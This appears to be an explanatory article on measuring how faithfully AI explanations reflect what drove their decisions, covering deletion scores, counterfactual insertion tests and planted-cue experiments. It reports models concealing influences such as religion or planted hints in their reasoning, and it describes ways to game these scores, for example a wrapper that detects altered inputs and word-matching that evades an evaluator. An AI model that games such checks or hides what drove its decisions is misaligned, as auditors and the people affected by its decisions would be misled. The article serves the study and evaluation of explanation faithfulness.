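# Transparency scores for AI-generated decision explanations: what they could measure and how they can be gamed

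## What a transparency score would measure

A transparency score is a number that researchers or auditors use to estimate how well an explanation of an AI system's decision reflects what produced the decision. These explanations take several forms. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers three: highlights, which mark the input words that weighed most in the decision; free-text explanations, which are written in ordinary sentences; and chains of thought, which are the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before it answers. An explanation written by the same model that made the decision is called a self-explanation. Self-explanations are easy to produce and usually read well, whether or not they are true.

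Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. The model refuses one applicant and gives low income as the reason. An auditor resubmits the application with only the postcode changed, and the model approves it. The changed application is a counterfactual, an input altered to test whether the decision changes too. Income was the same both times, so income alone cannot explain the different decisions.

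The bank example is invented, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) report a similar case with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They changed one sentence about religious affiliation in a loan application, kept the finances the same, and the decision flipped. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one answer but found that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other, and neither answer gave religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

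### Faithful, plausible, persuasive

Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what drove the decision. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Persuasiveness is how much it inclines the reader to accept the decision.

Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason. The explanation is unfaithful, but it is very plausible, and most applicants would probably believe it and give up. If the model had cited the postcode, the explanation would be faithful, but many readers would find it outrageous and complain. A plausible explanation can also fail to persuade. An applicant may agree that low income is a sensible reason for refusal and still dispute the decision because she got a raise last month. A letter stating only that "our system assessed 400 factors" gives no reason that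 anyone could find reasonable, but it may still stop the applicant from arguing.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. They add that a model can faithfully explain a wrong decision, so the quality of the decision is separate from both the plausibility and the faithfulness of the explanation.

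An explanation can cite a principle that the model doesn't consistently follow. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men despite that principle.

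Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

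The postcode test does not rule out that income also mattered. If a higher income would also have won approval, the explanation gives a real cause but omits another. But if no realistic rise in income would have changed the decision, the explanation is false, and an applicant who spends a year earning more because of it may be refused again. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a loan applicant to make the point that the output should change if a person acts on the listed factors.

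Explanations can fall between those possibilities, and Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers should grade their faithfulness instead of passing or failing them outright. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses information and will depart from what the model did on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counter-example can therefore expect to find one. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". On a graded measure, a method could count as faithful enough for one model or task but not another, or for only one region of inputs. The bank's explanations, for example, might be accurate for applicants with hardly any income but misleading for borderline cases, where the postcode can decide the outcome.

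The top of the scale could be defined by the four conditions that *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets for a chain of thought. Each step must matter to the conclusion (causal relevance), the conclusion must depend on the reasoning (causal dependence), the text must disclose every critical cause (completeness), and the reasoning must meet proper standards such as those of logic (soundness). The text need not record every internal computation. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can itself reason badly, which would make soundness optional, yet they count it among the jointly necessary conditions. A faithfulness score should not require soundness, because a model that refuses loans by postcode and admits it should score high.

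People also give reasons that did not influence their decisions, so the standard may seem too strict for a machine. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, and that training can teach a model to hide what influences its decisions. They add that researchers are allowed to inspect a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with a human mind.

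Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, made a related distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the reader's preferences or knowledge. For example, a descriptive decision tree, a branching chart of questions that imitates the model, might run 40 questions deep, and a researcher might cut everything below the tenth so that a person can follow it. Herman's "persuasive" therefore covers honest shortening as well as flattery, which makes it broader than the sense given above. Herman worried that, because people trust explanations that match their expectations, human ratings will beyond some point reward agreement with a reader's mistaken picture of the model. An applicant who assumes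 that banks look at income, for instance, will like an explanation about income. Experiments on readers have since examined this problem.

### Other uses of the same words

Inconsistent terminology is a persistent problem in this field. Subhash and colleagues found papers that use the same term for different quantities or give the same quantity different names, and Jacovi and Goldberg noted that some writers call plausibility "persuasiveness".

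The most misleading overlap concerns "faithfulness" itself, which in software that answers questions from documents means agreement with the source text. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, an online collection whose entries the intergovernmental organisation does not vet, gives this formula:

Faithfulness = (claims in the answer that the given context supports) / (all claims in the answer)

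The same entry also describes faithfulness as a measure of whether explanations reflect the true factors behind a model's outputs, but the formula cannot measure that. For example, a refusal letter might list the applicant's income and the sum she asked for, both copied correctly from her form. With the form as context, the letter scores 2/2 = 1, the maximum. It would get the same score even if her postcode had caused the refusal, because the formula doesn't account for factors the letter omits.

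Company transparency indices grade developers on how much they publish about matters such as training data and testing, not on how accurately their models explain decisions. A model's explanations could be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how much its developer publishes.

### Before the answer or after it

A model can write its explanation before or after its answer, and the order limits what a score can test. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses y for the answer, ε for the explanation, and ⊕ for joining one text to the next. The bank's model produces y ⊕ ε when it writes "Refused" and then gives its reason, and ε ⊕ y when it writes a paragraph about the applicant's finances and ends with the refusal.

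In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) separated two properties that researchers had studied under one name. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes the decision process, even if the model wrote it after deciding. It has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the reasoning text, which requires the text to come before the answer.

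An explanation can have either property without the other. An explanation written after the refusal cannot have caused it, but would be explanatorily faithful if it named the postcode. A paragraph about income might cause the refusal, so that rewriting it would reverse the decision, even though the postcode determined how harshly the model wrote it. The shifting debt ratio that Arcuschin and colleagues found may be an example, though their experiment did not test whether the answer depended on the text. Siegel and colleagues add that a model could come to use words differently from people, through gradual drift or hidden coding. The text would then produce the answer but misinform a human reader.

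Reasoning written before an answer is not necessarily causally faithful either. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for one that the model has fixed before its chain of thought begins. The reasoning is then post hoc, even though it appears before the answer. Siegel and colleagues thought that stronger models might solve more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which would allow more such cases.

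Many papers still treat the chain of thought as a record of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model to classify them. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, the methods or safety arguments depended on that assumption.

### The missing answer key

A model's explanations can't be checked against known answers the way its arithmetic can. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out that the reasoning process behind a language model's output is usually unknown.

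Human judges cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how a model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. An explanation can also help people do a task better without reflecting how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so perform better, even though the highlights were chosen at random.

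Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation against its internal computation. Barez and colleagues recount how one team traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model combined a kind of lookup table ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") with features that did the calculation. When asked how it had reached the answer, it instead described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. But the tools for such work often need extensive computing power and do not scale to the largest models, and even experts can find their output hard to interpret. The tools can also mislead. Siegel and colleagues recall a method that searched a model's internal activity for signs that it "knows" an answer to be untrue, but often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 statement about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that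 "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

For simple facts, researchers can create test cases where the correct explanation is known. Zaman and Srivastava edit copies of a model so that one treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both copies answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the explanation that is true of one copy is false of the other. Researchers can use such cases to test the scores themselves, but not to find out why a bank's model refused a loan.

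Every score therefore tests a consequence of faithfulness, something that ought to hold if the explanation is faithful. Four consequences underlie most of the proposals:

- Deleting the inputs that the explanation cites should change the decision, so removing the income figure ought to matter.
- A factor that influenced the decision, such as the postcode, should appear in the explanation; Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, defines faithfulness by the difference between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and those that truly were.
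- Someone who has read the explanation should be better at predicting what the system does with similar applications, the principle on which Mayne and colleagues build their score.
- Where the model reasons before it answers, changing the reasoning should change the answer.

Passing a test of this kind does not establish faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests do not measure faithfulness at all. Most of them compare one output with another, so they measure self-consistency, which a faithful explanation needs but an unfaithful one may also have. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) likewise places the existing measures at the level of text and behaviour. Siegel and colleagues reply that experiments on the input do reveal a property of the real process, because if changing the postcode reverses the decision, the decision depends on the postcode. They are right, but such an experiment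 shows only that an input mattered in that setting, not how it affected the decision.

Failing a test is also weaker evidence than it looks. Herrewijnen and colleagues list behaviors of language models that undermine the test's logic. The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change a decision. A model may also rely on what it learned in training after a tester has deleted the relevant words. One reversed decision after one edit may be noise, so testing 2,500 loan applications is better than relying on one striking pair.

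A score measures only a consequence of faithfulness, so it can rise without the explanation becoming more faithful. Raising a score this way is gaming, whether it is deliberate or a result of training. For example, a test might check only whether the explanation mentions the input that changed the decision, such as the applicant's postcode. A model that copies the whole application into its explanation would pass every time, but the applicant wouldn't learn which details affected the decision.

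Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) formally defined this weakness in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. Let I be how much a change to the input affected the decision, and E how much importance the explanation gives to that change. A score is α-gameable if some model can reach the value α with no statistical dependence between E and I. They proved that the mention test is 1-gameable, meaning a model can get full marks with explanations that carry no information about which changes mattered. Their definition does not cover subtler gaming, in which the explanations carry some information. For example, if auditors always vary the postcode, a model could learn to report the influence of postcodes accurately and leave out that of surnames.

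## Scores that delete parts of the input

The most direct way to test a highlight is to delete the highlighted words, rerun the model, and measure how much its confidence in the decision falls.

Most highlights come from an attribution method, which gives each part of an input, such as a word in a text or a pixel in a photograph, a number for its importance. Subhash and colleagues describe the result as a list with one number per feature, and the features with the largest numbers become the highlight. LIME, a popular method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Other methods use gradients, which measure how strongly the output changes in response to a tiny change in each word, or attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word.

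### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined the two standard scores. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives to its chosen answer on the full input x, and let r be the highlighted part of x. The scores' other two terms measure the probability of that same answer.

Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses a short film review as an example: "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model labels it positive with confidence 0.7. Without the highlighted words its confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave a confidence of 0.6, sufficiency would be 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because low sufficiency means the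 model hardly needed the rest of the review. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores, so anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check the definitions first.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness catch different faults. Suppose the model needs only one word of praise to reach its decision. A highlight on "like" alone would score well on sufficiency but close to zero on comprehensiveness, because the model would still reach the same decision from "great" after "like" was deleted.

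Both scores also depend on how many words the tester deletes, so DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for a baseline of random highlights. Attention weights scored 0.129, but they agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked as evidence. If the score is right, the attention highlights were more plausible than LIME's but less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question.

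### Inputs unlike anything in training

People don't write reviews with the key words missing, so a model given one may lose confidence because the text is strange, whether or not the missing words mattered. Suppose a bank's model approves an application and the explanation highlights the applicant's phone number. Deleting the number makes the form look incomplete, which may lower the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness would then be high even if replacing the number with any other phone number would not have changed the decision.

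In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out 90% of the pixels in photographs at random. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% on clean photographs to 0.5%. Classifiers trained from scratch on equally blanked photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there. In a second test, on artificial data with 4 useful features out of 16, they ranked the useless features as most important. Deleting features in that order still quickly reduced the original model's accuracy, which made the worst possible explanation look good.

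Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this objection needed a better argument. They point out that, for a single trained model, removing the words clearly lowered its confidence. They object instead that people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned, and it may not do so on inputs unlike the training data. In their example, a model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, then tested by replacing a word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. The model's score for the placeholder depends largely on its settings and random starting values. If "wonderful" scores 0.95 for "positive", its comprehensiveness is 0.05 when the placeholder scores 0.9 and 0.85 when the placeholder scores 0.1.

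The method of deletion also matters. Hase and colleagues compared five methods, treating a larger drop in model accuracy as a sign of stranger inputs. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with a placeholder or blocked the model's attention to them. Replacing a word's internal vector with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the placeholder did. Filling the gaps with plausible words from another language model often left accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method.

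Altered inputs are also easy to recognise, and in 2023 Hsia and colleagues used this to inflate the scores deliberately. They added a wrapper to a film-review classifier, with a detector that sorted each input into one of five cases: a whole review, the highlighted words from a positive or negative review, or the words left after deleting them from a positive or negative review. The wrapper passed whole reviews to the original model, but it output a confidence in the original label of 1 for highlighted words and 0 for the remaining words. In the example above, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, the highest value possible.

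The wrapper left the classifier's accuracy measure at 92.4, with the same highlights, but comprehensiveness rose for every attribution method:

| Source of the highlights | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random highlights on the wrapped model scored higher than every real method on the original model. When all were tested on the wrapped model, the real methods still scored higher than random highlights, so comprehensiveness still depends on which words are highlighted. But scores from two different models cannot be compared safely. There is no sign that ordinary models behave like this unless someone builds such a wrapper. A provider that wanted a high score could build one, and an auditor who looked only at decisions and highlights for whole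 reviews would see nothing unusual.

### Retraining and masked training

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining models on images with deleted pixels, so that the test images no longer differ in kind from the training data. In their procedure, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the tester deletes the pixels an attribution method ranks as most important from every training and test image, trains new models on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. If the attribution method is good, accuracy should fall sharply. Many popular methods did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random.

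Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained model is different from the one whose decisions need explaining. They also note that if two features carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until both are removed. And since ROAR scores a whole collection of explanations at once, a loan applicant can't use it to check whether her own explanation is accurate.

A high ROAR score may not reflect anything about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the highlights on images before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet with two kinds of blur the score improved in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurred highlights remove compact patches. When they deleted half of each bird photograph as randomly scattered pixels, retrained models reached 71% accuracy, compared with 28% when they deleted a random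 rectangle of the same size.

They also proved the point with a two-pixel image whose correct label always equals the first pixel. An accurate map marks whichever pixel the model uses, which is sometimes the second. A doctored map always marks the first. Deleting the first pixel removes all information about the label, so the doctored map gets the better score even though it would look the same for any model.

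Hase and colleagues kept the original model's role but changed its training. For every training text, they added a copy with between 50% and 95% of its words masked, so that masked texts were no longer strange to the model. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average but rose by up to 22.9 points on masked inputs. Comprehensiveness fell by as much as 24 points on a 100-point scale, so some of the high scores on ordinary models had evidently come from the strangeness of masked texts.

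This repair has to happen before the model goes into use, so it doesn't help an auditor given a finished system. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it removes the influence of random starting values. Masked text also remains recognisable as masked even when the model is familiar with it, so a provider could still add Hsia and colleagues' detector to a model trained this way.

Researchers also disagree about how to use a repaired score. Hase and colleagues searched directly for the highlights that scored best, and even trying random highlights and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. They consider such a search acceptable once the model has trained on masked texts. Hsia and colleagues reply that nobody has given a positive argument for why the repaired scores are useful. The doctored two-pixel map supports their caution, at least for retraining,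 because it shows that familiar inputs alone don't make a score informative about the model.

### Highlights that encode the answer

A highlight can also pass on the answer without giving evidence for it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined systems that train two networks together. A selector picks out part of the input, and a predictor has to name the label from that part alone. One such system, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor was still right 96% of the time. Since one pixel can't show a digit's shape, the selector had recognised the digit itself and encoded it in the pixel's position, and the predictor had learned the code.

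Hsia and colleagues give a version for text in which the selector highlights a full stop when the review is positive and a comma when it is negative. The predictor can recover every label, so the highlight looks fully sufficient, but a reader learns nothing from it. Retraining doesn't solve this, because the new model can also learn the code.

Joint training can hide real causes too. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that estimates a patient's risk of death. It uses either heart imaging or a chest X-ray, depending on the result of a blood test for heart injury. The selector can highlight the relevant scan and leave out the blood test, because the choice of scan already reveals the test's result.

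To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, a separate evaluator model trained on inputs with random parts masked. Because the masks are random, they contain no code for the evaluator to learn. If the evaluator can't predict the label from the highlighted part, the highlight probably relied on a code.

Hsia and colleagues beat this test by counting words. They used the training reviews to find the words most typical of each label, then highlighted the words in each review that best matched the classifier's answer. The method used no other information about the classifier. Suppose the classifier calls a review positive because it mentions a famous director. The method would highlight "wonderful" and "moving" instead of the director's name, and the evaluator would still label the review positive.

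They counted the trick as detected if the evaluator's accuracy fell more than 10% below the classifier's 92.5%. With one highlighted word, the evaluator's accuracy was 61.5%, so the trick was detected. With ten words it was 83.7% and with a hundred it was 92.4%, so the trick went undetected. Anyone who can query the evaluator directly can avoid detection with one word by trying words until the evaluator gives the desired label. Hase and colleagues note that EVAL-X also shares a weakness with ROAR, because both use a different model from the one that made the decision.

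Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, formally defined encoding and showed that evaluations rate explanations that encode higher than their visible content warrants. They also found encoding in explanations generated by a large language model, so the problem is not limited to selectors trained alongside a predictor.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

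Researchers still rely on these scores. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, call comprehensiveness and sufficiency "widely used", and the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls them "widely adopted". *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses both to check whether removing attention layers from a language model makes its explanations less faithful. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to six language models, alongside two other tests. Sun counts how often deletion changes the prediction instead of measuring the fall in confidence. That count is easier to interpret, but it ignores a drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.6 if the prediction stays the same.

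These scores need further changes for text generation, because there is no single label whose probability can fall. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) measures the probability of the correct next word after replacing the vectors of important words with zeros, and then after doing the same to all the other words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) deletes whole sentences from the prompt and uses a second model to check whether the new output still supports the original statement. Knowledge left over from training, a problem Herrewijnen and colleagues listed, is especially troublesome for text generation. A model asked for a biography of a famous physicist may give the right birthplace even after the tester deletes the sentence that stated it.

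Newer "soft" versions try to avoid abrupt deletion by keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods that give high scores to many words. A method that gives four words 0.9 each keeps 90% of the text on average, while one that gives them 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 keeps 30%. The first may look better on sufficiency because it keeps more of the text. Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share. At 30%, the first method would keep each of its four words with probability 0.3, which would make it clear that it doesn't distinguish between them. With this correction, no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The procedure still replaces words with zeros, so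 it does not remove the strangeness that Hase and colleagues measured.

Many of these papers use deletion to show that a new attribution method beats older ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes prompt sentences one after another and reports that its method won all 40 tests. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports first place on all five measures in one set of tests, and the same ranking after retraining. Agreement across several measures is better evidence than one high score, but less so when all the measures delete input, because they can share the same fault. Winning a deletion test shows that deleting the text a method marked changed the output more than deleting the text its rivals marked, but not how much of that change came from losing evidence and how much from damaging the text.

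## Scores that check whether the explanation mentions what changed the decision

Deletion tests work well for highlights, which mark the exact words to remove. Explanations in ordinary sentences rarely identify exact words, so testers add something to the input instead. If the addition changes the decision, a faithful explanation of the new decision should mention the addition.

### The Counterfactual Test

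A tester records the model's decision, inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the decision changes, the tester searches the new explanation for the inserted word. Atanasova and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 as the Counterfactual Test. Its score is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention:

Counterfactual Test = (influential insertions mentioned) / (all influential insertions)

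Siegel and colleagues, in the 2025 paper that defined gameability, ran the test on 75 models. Their program inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and a language model picked the most natural 5% of the altered sentences. In one task, the model being tested reads a short text and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. One text describes a teacher warning her students to be quiet in a museum, and the statement is that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered "neither". When the program changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to "contradicts", and its explanation repeated "exultantly".

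Another text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the statement is that the man is outdoors. The model gave "neither" a probability of 99.8%. When the word "greyish" was inserted to describe the building, the model gave "follows" a probability of 93.8%. Its explanation mentioned only the sweeping, so this insertion counts against the model. Few people would expect a building's colour to affect the answer, so testers have to find influential words by experiment.

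The formula ignores insertions that didn't change the answer, so it doesn't penalize a model for copying its whole input into the explanation. This makes the test 1-gameable. In the proof by Siegel and colleagues, the copying model answers at random, so its answer sometimes changes after an insertion by chance. Its explanation always contains the inserted word, so it scores 1.

### Penalising needless mentions

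The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024, also counts insertions that did not change the decision. It is the correlation between whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 or 0) and how much probability the insertion moved between answers. Inserting "exultantly" moved 0.97 of the probability. The CCT therefore captures shifts that the original test misses, such as a rise in an answer's probability from 1% to 49% that leaves the decision unchanged. The original test does count a rise from 49% to 51% if it reverses the decision.

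Companies that sell access to their models don't always reveal these probabilities, so the 2025 paper introduced the phi-CCT, which uses only whether the decision changed. Among insertions that changed the decision, let a be the number that the explanations mention and b the number they omit. Let c and d be the same counts for insertions that didn't change it.

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

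Suppose a tester makes 1,000 insertions and 100 of them change the decision. The explanations mention 60 of the 100 insertions that changed the decision and 90 of the 900 that didn't.

phi-CCT = (60 × 810 − 40 × 90) / √(100 × 900 × 150 × 850) ≈ 0.42

Across the 2025 experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, so testers lose little by ignoring the probabilities. The original Counterfactual Test accounted for only 9%. If a model's mentions don't depend on which insertions mattered, the CCT and phi-CCT both approach 0 as the number of insertions grows. Siegel and colleagues used this to prove that neither score is more than 0-gameable.

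A correlation has another weakness, because it depends on how often the insertions matter. Suppose the same model faces a set of insertions half of which change the decision, and its mention rates stay the same:

| | 100 of 1,000 influential | 500 of 1,000 influential |
|---|---|---|
| Influential insertions mentioned | 60 of 100 | 300 of 500 |
| Other insertions mentioned | 90 of 900 | 50 of 500 |
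| Counterfactual Test | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| phi-CCT | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| F-AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The phi-CCT rises although the model explains its decisions exactly as before. In one of the 2025 question sets, only 1.4% of insertions changed the Qwen model's decision. At that frequency, the mention rates in the table would give a phi-CCT of about 0.19.

F-AUROC, the last row, doesn't have this problem. The tester plots a point on a graph, with the mention rate for uninfluential insertions running across (0.10 here) and the rate for influential ones running up (0.60). Lines join the point to the bottom left corner, where explanations mention nothing, and to the top right corner, where they mention everything. The score is the area underneath, which for a single point above the diagonal is:

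F-AUROC = (1 + 0.60 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.75

A model that mentions influential and uninfluential words at the same rate scores 0.5. This is the lowest possible value, so the proof that F-AUROC is at most 0.5-gameable gives the tightest possible bound.

F-AUROC also accounts for verbosity. Siegel and colleagues asked for explanations at five settings, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". When influential insertions are rare, needless mentions lower phi-CCT, a correlation, more than omissions do, so the Qwen model scored as more faithful when its explanations were short. A provider could therefore raise its phi-CCT just by asking for shorter explanations. F-AUROC measures the area under the outer boundary of the points from all five settings, so a model scores higher if it picks the right words to mention at every length.

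A model could still do well on all these scores and mislead people about a loan decision. The insertions are single adjectives and adverbs, so the test doesn't measure the influence of anything else. If an application already contains one sufficient reason for refusal, adding a second doesn't change the decision, so the test counts the second reason as unimportant. The program also counts a word as mentioned even when the explanation describes it as irrelevant.

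The test questions also affect the score because they call for common sense, and a competent model will often use the same reasons that a sensible person would give. Siegel and colleagues point out that such a model may score well because it has learned to write plausible explanations, even if they don't accurately describe its decision. Plausible explanations would no longer match the real reasons in cases where people would disapprove of those reasons. A bank would have a motive not to mention a postcode, for example, whereas the greyish building is odd but harmless.

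### Planted cues

Cue experiments create that conflict by planting a hint that a good answer shouldn't depend on. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early example, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted cues such as an answer attributed to an authority, or example questions whose correct answers followed a pattern in their position. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

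In April 2025, Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models were given a cue to the answer, which Anthropic compared to a note slipped to a student before an exam. When the models used the cue, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. When the cue said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the cue were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

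Anthropic also rewarded Claude for choosing wrong answers that matched the cues. The model learned to follow the cues on more than 99% of questions, but in most test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Anthropic cautioned that the questions were multiple-choice and easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down what it relies on.

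Later experiments tightened the scoring. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, and every cue suggests a wrong answer:

Mention rate = (switches to the cued answer where the reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence) / (all switches to the cued answer)

The questions are open-ended, which makes a model less likely to give the cued answer by chance. On a question with four options, a model that changed its answer at random would pick the cued option a third of the time, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had followed the cue.

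Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs, and a judge model found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The figure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it varied just as widely with the type of cue:

| What the cue claimed | Mention rate |
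|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Young suggests that training models to flag ethical violations may explain why they mentioned cues about grading and stolen answers so often. Models were least likely to mention the social cues, which makes flattery and undue deference harder to detect. An average over all five types of cue would also change if the tester simply used more cues about stolen answers.

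Newer models scored higher than older ones in two families. DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9% against 74.8% for R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% against 56.3% for QwQ-32B. R1's 74.8% is almost double the 39% that Anthropic reported for it. Young gives three likely reasons: the new cues were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge model used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Mention rates from different experiments are therefore not comparable, even for a model with the same name.

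The score also depends on which text the tester reads. Young searched the private reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords linked to each cue. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained one, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The keyword search is crude, but it alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A bank could report a high score for its model's reasoning while sending applicants only the final answer, which omits the deciding factor.

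### The wording of the request

Prompt instructions can change the result even more. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. When the prompt asked only for step-by-step thinking, 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8%). Telling them to look for and report hints raised the rate to 100%.

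In further tests, the instruction to report hints, which had produced that perfect score, lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made models 23.7 points more likely to choose the cued answer. On questions with no cue, Mehta's program still counted 68.2% of responses as reporting one. Some of these may be counting errors, because the program looked for words such as "hint", "metadata" and "notice", and so would count a truthful "I notice no hints" as reporting a hint. The same flaw could have inflated the 100%.

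Mehta's 20.7% also measures something different from Young's 69.7% because it covers every trial, including those where the model ignored the cue and had no influence to report. GPT-5.2 mentioned cues in only 2.0% of its ordinary responses, but that would not be a fault if it had rarely followed the cues.

Mehta later asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and in 99.4% of replies they said they had. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them. The replies are weak evidence for that, because the original question was still in the conversation. A model could find the hint by rereading the text when asked, even if the hint had played no part in its first answer.

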